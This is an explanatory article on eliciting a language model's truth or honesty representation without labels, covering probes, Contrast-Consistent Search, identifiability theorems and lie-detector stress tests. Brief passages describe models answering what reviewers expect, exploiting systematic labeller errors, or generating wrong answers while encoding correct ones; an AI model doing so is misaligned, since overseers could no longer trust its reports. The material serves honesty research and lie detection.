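# Finding a language model's concept of truth or honesty without labels

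## Truth, belief and honesty, and what counts as working without labels

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. In doing so it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, and researchers have repeatedly found information in those numbers about whether a statement is true. They usually extract it by collecting statements that people have labeled true or false and fitting a small classifier to the model's numbers for those statements. Some researchers, fewer in number, look for the model's concept of truth or honesty without using labels. They hope the result will still hold where people label statements wrongly or cannot label them at all. Whether this can succeed depends on which concept they are looking for and what they count as working without labels.

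### Activations, directions and probes

Take the question "Are cats mammals?", an example from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and give the model the text "Are cats mammals? Yes". The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer adds to each vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step, leaving out a rescaling, as

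new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. To represent a whole statement, researchers usually take the activation at its last token, because attention can bring in information from all the tokens before it. In the cat example, the last token is "Yes", and its activation at a given layer, such as layer 30, is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

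A direction in that space is another vector, θ. Multiplying the activation *h* by θ entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, θ·*h*, which measures how far the activation lies along θ. If this number is high for true statements and low for false ones, θ is a truth direction. A given concept may not have such a direction. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known exceptions.

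A linear probe turns the number into a probability:

*p* = σ(θ·*h* + *b*),

where *b* shifts the threshold and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train it with labels, one records activations for statements of known truth value and adjusts θ and *b* until the probe gives high probabilities to the true ones and low probabilities to the false ones. The language model itself stays as it was. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 true and 800 false statements, with a penalty on large entries in θ. They chose which layers to read by leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it, and settled on layers 30 and 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Labelled probes of this general kind averaged 83.7% accuracy over ten question sets and five older models in the experiments of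 Burns and colleagues, who treat that figure as a ceiling for methods without labels.

High accuracy shows that a probe can read the information from the model's activations, but not that later layers use it, or that the probe has found truth rather than something that accompanies truth in the training data. One standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compare. This exposes a probe that merely memorises, but not one that has learned a correlate of truth. Detecting the latter requires data in which truth and the correlate favour opposite answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built such data and ran eight published truth and lie probes through three tests of this kind. Each probe failed at least one. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting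 rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect whether the model is following instructions will score "[11]" higher.

### Four things a probe might track

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the true answer, the model's best guess, the answer the model gives and the answer a typical person would give are all "Yes". Because they agree, it is easy to miss that a probe that gets a thousand such questions right could be tracking any of them. The table compares the cat question with cases where these answers differ.

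| Question | True answer | Agent's best guess | Agent's answer | What people would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the player offside? (the linesmen were wrong) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they trust the linesmen |
| Does the Earth orbit the Sun? (the model is playing Aristotle) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the aether carry light? (the people are Darwin's contemporaries) | No | No | No | Yes |
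| Is this code correct? (it has a bug too subtle for the reviewer) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An answer is truthful when it matches the first column of answers and honest when it matches the second. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this exact. They describe the world by a causal model, a set of variables with arrows for which influences which and probabilities attached, and they give the agent a causal model of its own, which may be wrong. Let *Y* be the variable that the question is about. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y* in the world. It is honest if, for every possible value *y′*,

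P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | *o*),

where P is probability under the agent's own model and *o* is what the agent observes when it answers. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess, however weak. An agent that gives "Yes" a probability of 51% answers honestly with a flat "Yes", which some readers will find too generous. Friedl and colleagues chose the definition because language models mostly make plain assertions and seldom report probabilities. They also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world, which sets aside the awkward possibility that nothing inside the network corresponds to "mammal". Whether language models have beliefs at all is a matter of dispute; the definition requires only that the system have some probabilistic model of its surroundings.

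Belief is easy to confuse with honesty, but a model can have a belief about a proposition without giving an answer, and honesty applies only to its answers. If a user types "Cats are reptiles", the model may represent the sentence as false before it has said anything that could be honest or dishonest.

The offside case comes from Friedl and colleagues. A referee passes on the call of linesmen who are right 99% of the time. This time they are wrong, so his call is honest but untrue. They add a second referee, who wrongly believes that his perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes, so he discounts their report and disallows a good goal. His call is also honest but untrue. The first referee needed more information, and the second needed a better model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, having both is enough: a capable enough agent whose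 observations settle the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful.

Sturgeon and colleagues open with the example of a model playing Aristotle, which denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, and ask whether anything changes inside the model. They used a probe to score statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters moved the falsehoods those characters would have believed by only 0.05 towards "true". Taken at face value, this means the fine-tuning changed what the model said but hardly changed what it believed. But those falsehoods scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have started near 0.38, well above the average false statement. They include claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which educated people once sincerely asserted, so the probe may partly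 measure how often people have said something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

A model's report can also differ from its belief without role-play. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Orgad and colleagues showing that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

In the code example, an agent learns from an engineer's verdicts and then meets a flaw that the engineer would miss. If it answers "correct" because the engineer would, it is what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, and its answer matches only the human opinion in that row. What is true can also differ from what the listener expects to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests this case with a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement defies the user's expectation.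 Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four but did poorly on this case.

Experimenters need a working stand-in for belief. Von Klinski and colleagues use "default belief", meaning whatever the model consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which they check by sampling five answers per question. They count any output that contradicts this belief as a lie, even one that suits the character the model is playing. They also discard every question on which the default answer is factually wrong. This is sensible if the aim is to catch a model contradicting what it knows, but it makes truth and default belief coincide on every remaining question, so a probe that passes could be tracking either.

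### Why anyone would avoid labels

The labels people give can include their own mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human text may learn common misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings may learn to produce errors that raters do not notice. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random labelling errors from systematic ones. If labellers make random mistakes on one animal question in twenty, the true answer is still the most likely to earn reward. But a system that can predict that labellers will consistently call dolphins fish earns more reward by answering "fish".

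There are also questions that nobody can label. Suppose an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and no instrument recorded sunshine. The developers can reward correct answers about rain, but they cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine, even though the system may be able to infer it. Giving people more data does not always help. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone's operator receives the same laser-scanner feed as the drone but cannot interpret it.

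Belief is also difficult to label, because nobody can look up what a model believes. Labellers use labels of truth instead, on questions where they trust the model to know the answer. These are questions like the one about cats, on which the candidates agree.

Methods that don't use labels still depend on human choices. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that in computer vision these choices enter through the selection of images and the training objective. For example, many methods teach a network to ignore whether an image has been flipped left to right, which does no harm with cats but can change the meaning of a road sign. Lao examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title, published at one leading conference between 2020 and 2025, and found that they relied increasingly on networks others had already trained. Lao accepts that all learning involves human choices, but concludes that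 authors should state which ones they made, not that the word "unsupervised" is meaningless. The argument also applies to language models, because people wrote the training text, and so human opinion has shaped the activations before anyone picks a method for reading them.

### A ladder of supervision

It helps, then, to sort methods by what a person has to supply, from least to most.

| Rung | What a person supplies | In the running example |
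|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | A body of text | Activations for any text, with no question singled out |
| A chosen prompt | Wording that poses the task | "Are cats mammals?", then a comparison of the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" |
| Contrast pairs | Two opposite answers to each question | "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", with no word on which is right |
| One bit | Which end of the direction means "true" | The single fact that the "Yes" version belongs at the true end |
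| Grouped or paired examples | Which examples differ, or which setting each came from | Answers sorted by whether the prompt called for an assistant or a conspiracy theorist |
| Labels on easy cases | Answers to simple questions | "Yes" for cats, in the hope that the probe also works on obscure fossils |
| Labels on the target cases | Answers to the questions of interest | The right answers for the fossils as well |

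Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compare methods from most of these rungs. Their simplest baseline only prompts the model. Other methods use contrast pairs, which are two versions of the same text, one with "Yes" added and one with "No". They record the activation at the end of each version, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the biggest difference within a pair would probably be the added word. They then either run Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which fits a probe that gives the two versions opposite, confident scores, or take the direction along which the differences vary most. They also train a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers and test it on solutions to school mathematics problems.

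People call several of these methods unsupervised, though they use labels to different degrees. CCS trains without labels, but its objective doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues score both readings against the answers and keep the better one, which turns a probe with 40% accuracy into one with 60%. They also sketch a way to choose without labels. Canavan and colleagues likewise pick the sign that best ranks true above false. They also read activations from the layer where CCS does best on their unmodified mathematics problems, and finding that layer requires the answers too. The smaller of their two models has 32 layers, so this choice can carry up to five bits of label information, compared with one for the sign. Burns and colleagues also balance each question set between the two answers, which requires labels. Both papers disclose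 these steps.

A higher rung provides more information, but a probe can still learn the wrong thing from it. If every lie in the data comes from a conspiracy-theorist prompt and every truth from an assistant prompt, the prompt alone predicts the label, so a probe may learn to detect the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers under the same persona prompt, many probes trained on labels failed. Even at the top rung, a million correct labels on questions like the one about cats would determine the sign, the layer and much else, but truth, belief and human opinion would still fit those labels equally well.

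So the amount of supervision matters less than whether it distinguishes between the candidate probes. At each rung, some set of probes fits everything the person has supplied. Some differences within that set are harmless, such as the difference between θ and 2θ, which rank all statements in the same order. But replacing θ with −θ swaps true and false, and a probe that tracks popular opinion instead of the model's belief may go unnoticed until the two disagree. Which rung, if any, leaves only one answer?

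## The theorem that unlabelled data cannot separate hidden factors

Without further assumptions, no method that uses only activations is guaranteed to find truth among the hidden factors that shaped them. Mathematicians proved versions of this result decades before language models existed, and the proof requires little more than a bell curve and a rotation. It is less clear how far the result applies to a network that researchers can query and alter.

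### When the data settle the answer

A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in its unknowns. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be two ways of filling them in, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ the distributions that result. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the model identifiable if

*P*₁ = *P*₂ implies *a*₁ = *a*₂.

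They illustrate this with a coin. Enough flips reveal the probability of heads, so a model with that probability as its only unknown is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of flips can distinguish them. A better estimation algorithm would not help, because the model itself allows different values of μ and σ to produce the same distribution of flips.

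Applied strictly, this definition would rule out almost every model with hidden factors, since nothing in the data determines the factors' order or units. Researchers therefore ask for identifiability up to a stated set of changes. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) allows reordering the factors and rescaling each one separately, even unevenly, because independent factors stay independent under these changes. Reversing a factor's sign is also allowed. That is reasonable for an object's position in a picture, but for truth it leaves undetermined which end means "true".

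For networks that learn hidden factors, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had often run together. Suppose that two training runs both reach the lowest possible loss and learn the functions *f* and *f′*, each of which turns an input into a list of numbers. The representation is statistically identifiable if, for any two such runs, some allowed change *h* gives

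‖*f* − *h*∘*f′*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is the largest gap over all inputs, leaving aside inputs of probability zero, and ε is the tolerance. It is structurally identifiable if every such run recovers the true factors *u*:

‖*h*∘*f* − *u*‖ ≤ ε.

If every run is right, the runs also agree with each other, given a mild limit on *h*. But runs can agree without being right, for example if every run finds popular opinion instead of truth. Comparing runs requires no labels, but it cannot detect this error. Whether two runs count as agreeing also depends on which changes *h* may make. If *h* may rotate the representation, they count as agreeing even when one keeps truth and opinion in separate coordinates and the other blends them.

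### A rotation by 45 degrees

Give every statement two scores: *t* for how true it is and *c* for how widely people believe it. Suppose, unrealistically, that the scores are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new scores:

*u* = (*t* − *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*t* + *c*)/√2.

The score *u* is high for truths that few people believe, and *v* is high for truths that nearly everyone believes. A true but unpopular statement, with *t* = 1 and *c* = −1, has *u* = 1.41 and *v* = 0. Each new score gives truth and opinion equal weight.

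The new pair still has the same distribution as the old one. The probability density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(*t*² + *c*²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, since *u*² + *v*² = *t*² + *c*². So *u* and *v* are also independent standard Gaussians.

Suppose that some function *g* turns the original scores into an activation, *x* = *g*(*t*, *c*). The same activation is also a function of the new scores:

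*x* = *g*((*u* + *v*)/√2, (*v* − *u*)/√2).

The activations could now have come from either of two pairs of hidden factors: "true" and "people believe it", or "truer than people think" and "true and popular". In both accounts, the factors are independent and follow bell curves. Both also predict the same activations with the same frequencies, so a method that receives only activations cannot tell which account is correct.

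Statisticians have long known this as the problem of factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain it partly by counting unknowns. Variances and covariances completely describe a Gaussian with mean zero. Two measurements have only three of these, but mixing two factors linearly into two measurements involves four unknown coefficients.

Gaussian factors are a special case when the mixing is linear. If at most one factor is Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors, up to order and scale. ICA is a family of methods for separating mixed independent signals, such as voices at a party recorded by several microphones. But if the mixing can be nonlinear, avoiding Gaussian factors no longer helps.

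### The theorem and its proof

The best-known modern statement comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their Theorem 1 concerns a list of two or more hidden factors, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), which are independent and have a probability density. For any such list, they prove that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* from the possible values of *z* onto themselves with two properties:

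- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*;
- every coordinate of *f*(*z*) changes when any single factor changes (formally, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, except on a set of probability zero).

The proof converts each factor to a Gaussian variable, rotates the variables together, and reverses the conversion. The table shows these steps for two equally true statements, one unpopular and one popular. Before the rotation, the first number in each pair represents truth and the second represents popularity.

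| Step | True but unpopular | True and popular |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each score by its percentile, which spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian | 1.28, −0.84 | 1.28, 0.84 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1.50, 0.31 | 0.31, 1.50 |
| Turn the results back into percentiles | 0.93, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.93 |

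The last step converts each of these percentiles back to a value on the factor's original scale. After the second step the factors are independent standard Gaussians, so the rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, and the remaining steps restore the original distribution, whatever it was. The conversions treat each coordinate separately, so only the rotation mixes them. It mixes all of them, so the two statements end up with different values for both numbers even though they differ only in popularity. With two factors, any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees works, so there are infinitely many such functions. For more than two factors, Locatello and colleagues give a family of reflections that has the same effect.

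A disentangled representation is one in which each coordinate tracks exactly one underlying factor. Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled for *z*. By the theorem, a second account of the same data has *f*(*z*) as its hidden factors, and the representation is completely entangled for those factors. The method cannot distinguish the two accounts, however much data it has, so its representation must fail to disentangle the factors in at least one of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with learning from labels, where even a simple vote among enough of the nearest labelled examples approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

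The idea goes back at least to 1952, when the mathematician Georges Darmois found a way to construct independent factors. For example, we can replace each child's height with its percentile among children of the same age. Height depends on age, but these percentiles are spread evenly at every age, so they are independent of age. In the same way, we can treat almost any feature of the data as one factor and construct a second factor that is independent of it.

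Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, used this reasoning to show that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions unless something limits the mixing functions. They published a fuller version in 1999. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out a consequence they call absurd, which is that any raw measurement can itself pass as one of the independent factors. For a language model, that measurement could be the 17th entry of the activation vector. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and present an explicit construction, in which every new factor mixes every old one, as their main new contribution.

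### Testing the premises on a language model

The theorem as stated does not cover truth and popular belief, because it assumes independent factors and people believe true statements more often than false ones. Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to dependent factors, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that it does. They apply Darmois's trick to one factor after another until all are independent Gaussians, then rotate them and reverse the conversion. The result is *z′* = *g*⁻¹(*M g*(*z*)), where *g* is the conversion and *M* the rotation. If anything, dependent factors are harder to separate, because a method cannot search for them by looking for independence.

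The theorem also assumes that the factors have a density. A statement is usually either true or false, and a variable with only two values has no density. The proof then fails at its first step, because all true statements share one value and percentiles cannot spread them out. Yeredor (2010) showed in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* that yes-or-no factors mixed only by exclusive or (XOR) are identifiable if and only if none of them is equally likely to be yes or no. XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

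Applied to truth, the XOR of "true" and "people believe it" is "people are mistaken". Suppose that truth is independent of popularity and that exactly half the statements are true. People are then mistaken about half of what they believe and half of what they reject, so "mistaken" is independent of "believed", and the pair "believed" and "mistaken" looks just as fundamental as "believed" and "true". If 60% of the statements are true, people are mistaken about 40% of what they believe and 60% of what they reject, and this dependence shows that "mistaken" is the mixed factor. Experimenters often balance their question sets evenly between the two answers, as Burns and colleagues did, but in this simplified setting an even split is the only proportion that makes the two pairs indistinguishable. This way around the theorem also relies on XOR mixing, and if the factor of interest is the model's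 confidence in a statement, which can take any value from 0 to 1, the theorem's density premise is plausible again.

The proof also allows the hidden factors to combine into data in any way. The blended account is available only if its own mixing function, which has to reverse all the steps in the table, is permitted. Gresele and colleagues point out that this function depends on the distribution of the factors, as though the mixing had been adjusted to suit them. They consider such solutions unnatural and look for a principled way to exclude them. A trained language model is a fixed function, so if a researcher feeds it statements with a different spread of popularity, a blend that looked independent before will generally stop looking independent. If concepts correspond to directions, even approximately, the mixing is close to linear and most of the distortions in the proof are unavailable,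 though exactly Gaussian factors still could not be separated.

Finally, the theorem assumes that a method can use only the distribution of the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that Darmois's counterexample requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution, with no information in their order or grouping. The theorem's assumption does not hold for someone studying a trained language model, because they know which text produced each activation. They can ask whether cats are mammals and append "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another, or put the same statement in an encyclopedia and in a conspiracy theorist's blog. They can also add a vector to an activation partway through the network and check whether the answer changes.

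That may still not make truth recoverable. Someone who pairs "Yes" with "No" has already directed the method towards a particular difference, so the extra information comes partly from a human choice. Interventions show whether a direction affects the model's answers. But a direction that flips "Yes" to "No" might represent either the model's own belief or what the model expects people to say, and on the question about cats both would have the same effect.

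The theorem applies again when a researcher records a few million activations, discards the texts and passes the vectors to an algorithm, which can then use only the distribution of the activations. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, usually works under these conditions. Whether it recovers more than an arbitrary blend depends on its built-in biases, such as the bias towards using few entries, and on whether the model's concepts happen to suit them. Knowing how the language model was trained does not remove the ambiguity either. According to Nelson and colleagues, even perfect training on unlimited data would fix the last-layer representation of a GPT-type model only up to a linear transformation, such as a 45-degree rotation.

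### Twelve thousand models

Hidden factors might be easier to separate in real data than in the theorem's worst case. To test this, Locatello and colleagues ran a large experiment on pictures whose true factors, such as an object's shape and position, they already knew. They compared six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, here ten, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. During training, a penalty pushes the numbers towards independent standard Gaussians. The six variants change this penalty in different ways, all meant to encourage one factor per number.

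The researchers gave every method the same network design and chose six penalty strengths for each in advance. They trained every combination on seven data sets with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and other chance events in training. This produced 12,600 models, which they scored on six published measures of disentanglement. One measure takes two batches of pictures that share a single factor, such as shape, and tests whether a classifier can identify that factor from the encoder's numbers. Computing any of the six requires the true factors or a great many labels.

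No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in a model's score. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to recognise the good runs without labels. They tried quantities such as how accurately the decoder rebuilds the pictures, and found no clear relation to disentanglement. They also used labels to choose the method and penalty strength on one data set, and reused those settings on another. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement changed too. On the original data set and measure, with only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7%. Good settings therefore help a little on a new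 data set, but they don't guarantee a good run even on the original one.

One of the less prominent findings is directly relevant to methods that optimise a stand-in for the real goal. The VAE encoder outputs a mean for each number plus some random noise, and most of the penalties apply to the noisy version. As the penalty grew stronger, the noisy numbers generally became less correlated, as intended, but the means, which people use as the representation, generally became more correlated. Only the method that penalises correlations among the means directly kept those correlations consistently low.

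Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an enlarged version of the study, covering more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, reached the same conclusions. The experiment is still weaker evidence than the theorem, and its scope is narrower. It tested one family of methods on small and mostly artificial pictures, and that family starts from Gaussian factors, where the rotation problem is most obvious. Other methods may do better. Nelson and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder, with no special penalty for disentanglement, and applied linear ICA to the numbers it produced. Over four image data sets, this approach averaged 0.65 on a measure of how far each number encodes a single factor, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. But they used labels to select the training settings,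 so their result does not show how to recognise a good model without them.

Locatello and colleagues call the task "fundamentally impossible" only without inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a method favour one solution among those that fit equally well. They write that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They want researchers to state their assumptions both about which solutions the method favours and about why the favoured solution would be the true one. A strong enough preference could make every training run agree, which would give statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability also requires the preference to match the facts, and the unlabelled data cannot confirm that it does. CCS, for instance, favours probes that give a statement and its negation opposite scores. It depends on the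 model whether its belief fits that description better than its estimate of popular opinion does, and the preference does not establish this.

They advised moving away from the purely unsupervised setting, towards data with a time order, examples in known groups, or systems that can interact with what they observe. A small number of labels also helped a lot. Locatello (2021) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, that on the seven data sets he considered, imprecise labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples were enough to train disentangled models and to select them.

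## Assumptions and side information that make hidden factors recoverable

The impossibility theorem applies to data from one unchanging distribution and a mixing function that can take any smooth, invertible form. Hidden factors can become recoverable if the mixing is simple, if the data come from several settings or in related pairs, or if the factors produce features in the data that no smooth mixing can remove. The proofs assume unlimited data, and nearly all of them leave the factors' order, scale and sign undetermined.

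### Two collections of statements

Suppose again that every statement has a score *t* for truth and a score *c* for popularity, both Gaussian with mean 0 and independent of each other. A network rotates the scores by an unknown angle into two measurements. If the angle is about 37 degrees, with cosine 0.8 and sine 0.6, the measurements are

*x*₁ = 0.8*t* − 0.6*c* and *x*₂ = 0.6*t* + 0.8*c*.

In one collection of statements, both scores have variance 1. *x*₁ then has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, *x*₂ also has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other angle gives the same variances and covariance. These three numbers fully determine a Gaussian with mean zero, so nobody can find the angle from this collection.

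Now add a collection with more glaring truths and falsehoods, which raises the variance of *t* to 4 and leaves that of *c* at 1. The covariance matrix of the measurements becomes:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 2.92 | 1.44 |
| *x*₂ | 1.44 | 2.08 |

An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying this matrix by (0.8, 0.6) gives (3.2, 2.4), which is four times as long, and multiplying it by (−0.6, 0.8) leaves that vector unchanged. These are the directions along which *t* and *c* vary, so we can recover the angle from the matrix without knowing whether any statement is true. We can't tell which end means "true", because (−0.8, −0.6) is also an eigenvector.

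If the new collection also has more extremes of popularity, so that both variances rise to 4, the matrix has 4s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. It stretches every direction equally, so the angle again cannot be recovered. When the mixing is linear but not necessarily a rotation, one needs both collections, and comparing their covariance matrices reveals the factors only if the variances of *t* and *c* change by different ratios.

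A shift in the factors' averages is less useful for recovering them. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if Gaussian factors keep their variances and only their means change between settings, every rotation of the factors still fits the data. Choosing one rotation requires a further assumption, such as that the shift affected only truth. Anyone who treats the difference between average activations under an honest prompt and a dishonest one as a truth direction is making that assumption.

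### Auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the idea of comparing settings to nonlinear mixing. They assume that each data point *x* comes with an auxiliary variable *u*, such as the time of a recording, the sound that accompanies an image, or a class label. Given *u*, the *n* factors *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ must be independent:

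log *p*(*s* | *u*) = *q*₁(*s*₁, *u*) + … + *q*ₙ(*s*ₙ, *u*).

The mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. The demanding condition, called the Assumption of Variability, is that *u* affects the factors strongly and in diverse ways. At any point, there must be 2*n* + 1 values of *u* for which the slopes and curvatures of the functions *q*ᵢ differ in linearly independent ways, so two factors need at least five values. The theorem then recovers each factor up to an invertible function of that factor alone. For example, a recovered truth score might be stretched or reversed, but it would not be mixed with popularity.

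The method finds the factors by training a network to distinguish real pairs (*x*, *u*) from pairs in which *u* has been shuffled. If the network is suitably restricted, its hidden units converge on the factors as the amount of data grows without limit.

Khemakhem and colleagues built the auxiliary variable into a variational autoencoder, which they called an identifiable VAE, or iVAE. The model assumes that each factor's distribution depends on *u* through *k* parameters. For *n* factors, they require *nk* + 1 settings of *u* in which the changes in these parameters form an invertible matrix. For Gaussians whose variances alone change, *k* is 1 and the parameter is proportional to 1/variance, so two factors need three settings. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) work, because 1/variance changes by (−0.75, 0) and (0, −0.75) relative to the first setting. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 4) and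 (9, 9) fail, because the changes are (−0.75, −0.75) and (−0.89, −0.89), which lie on one line, as in the earlier equal-ratio failure. These conditions alone identify the factors only up to a linear mixing of transformed factors. Further conditions, mostly on smoothness, remove the mixing, and they hold when only the variances change but not when only the means do.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 settings of 1,000 points each, the iVAE's recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover them. In another simulation, one measurement's average differed so much between settings that this measurement alone was enough to identify the setting. An earlier method, trained to classify the settings, did so accurately without separating the factors. The iVAE, which has to model all the data, avoided this problem.

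The guarantee is still far from practical because, as *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out, it requires an infinitely flexible model, infinite data and training that finds the global optimum. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that neither theory establishes how many examples are enough. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim about discrete observations after finding an error in the proof. This affects words more than activations, which are continuous. For discrete concepts, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) instead derives guarantees from next-token prediction.

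The order of tokens in a text can also serve as an auxiliary variable. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models concepts in a language model as influencing one another both across time and at the same moment. It proves that the concepts can be recovered, up to their order and scale, if the mixing is linear, the influences are sparse, and different concepts have different patterns over time. For this result to separate truth from popularity, the two would need to follow different patterns over time, and it is not obvious that they do, since a passage that keeps making true statements usually keeps making widely believed ones.

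### Pairs that share some factors

Side information can describe how individual examples relate, as well as the settings of whole collections. In the rotated-scores example, suppose each statement has a partner that differs from it in truth or in popularity, but not both. The difference between the partners' measurements lies along (0.8, 0.6) when truth changed and along (−0.6, 0.8) when popularity changed. Plotted together, these differences form a cross whose arms are the two factors, even if nobody knows which factor changed in each pair.

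Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove a general version for any smooth, invertible mixing of independent, continuous factors. One has to know how many factors change within a pair, but not which ones. Which factors change must also vary enough that, for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs sometimes have that factor as the only one unchanged in both. This second condition fails if truth and popularity always change together. When both conditions hold, one can recover the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each.

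Their practical method does not require knowing how many factors changed between the two examples. It compares an encoder's outputs for the two examples and treats a coordinate as shared if its difference falls below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences. They trained more than 15,000 models on five sets of pictures and found that the models reliably learned disentangled representations. They could also select good models without labels, which Locatello and his co-authors had not managed in the earlier study of unpaired pictures.

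Sometimes a researcher knows which factor a pair of examples shares. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares such pairs with labels for one factor and with rankings of which of two examples has more of that factor. It splits disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A coordinate is consistent with truth if truth never changes while the coordinate stays fixed. It is restricted to truth if changing only that coordinate changes nothing except truth.

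All three kinds of help guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. Suppose someone labels every statement for truth, and the learned coordinates are *t* (truth) and *c* − *t* (popularity minus truth). The first coordinate measures truth perfectly, but raising it while holding *c* − *t* fixed raises popularity by the same amount. Anyone who used it to make a model more truthful would therefore also push the model towards popular answers. Information about popularity would solve this problem, because consistency for every factor implies full disentanglement.

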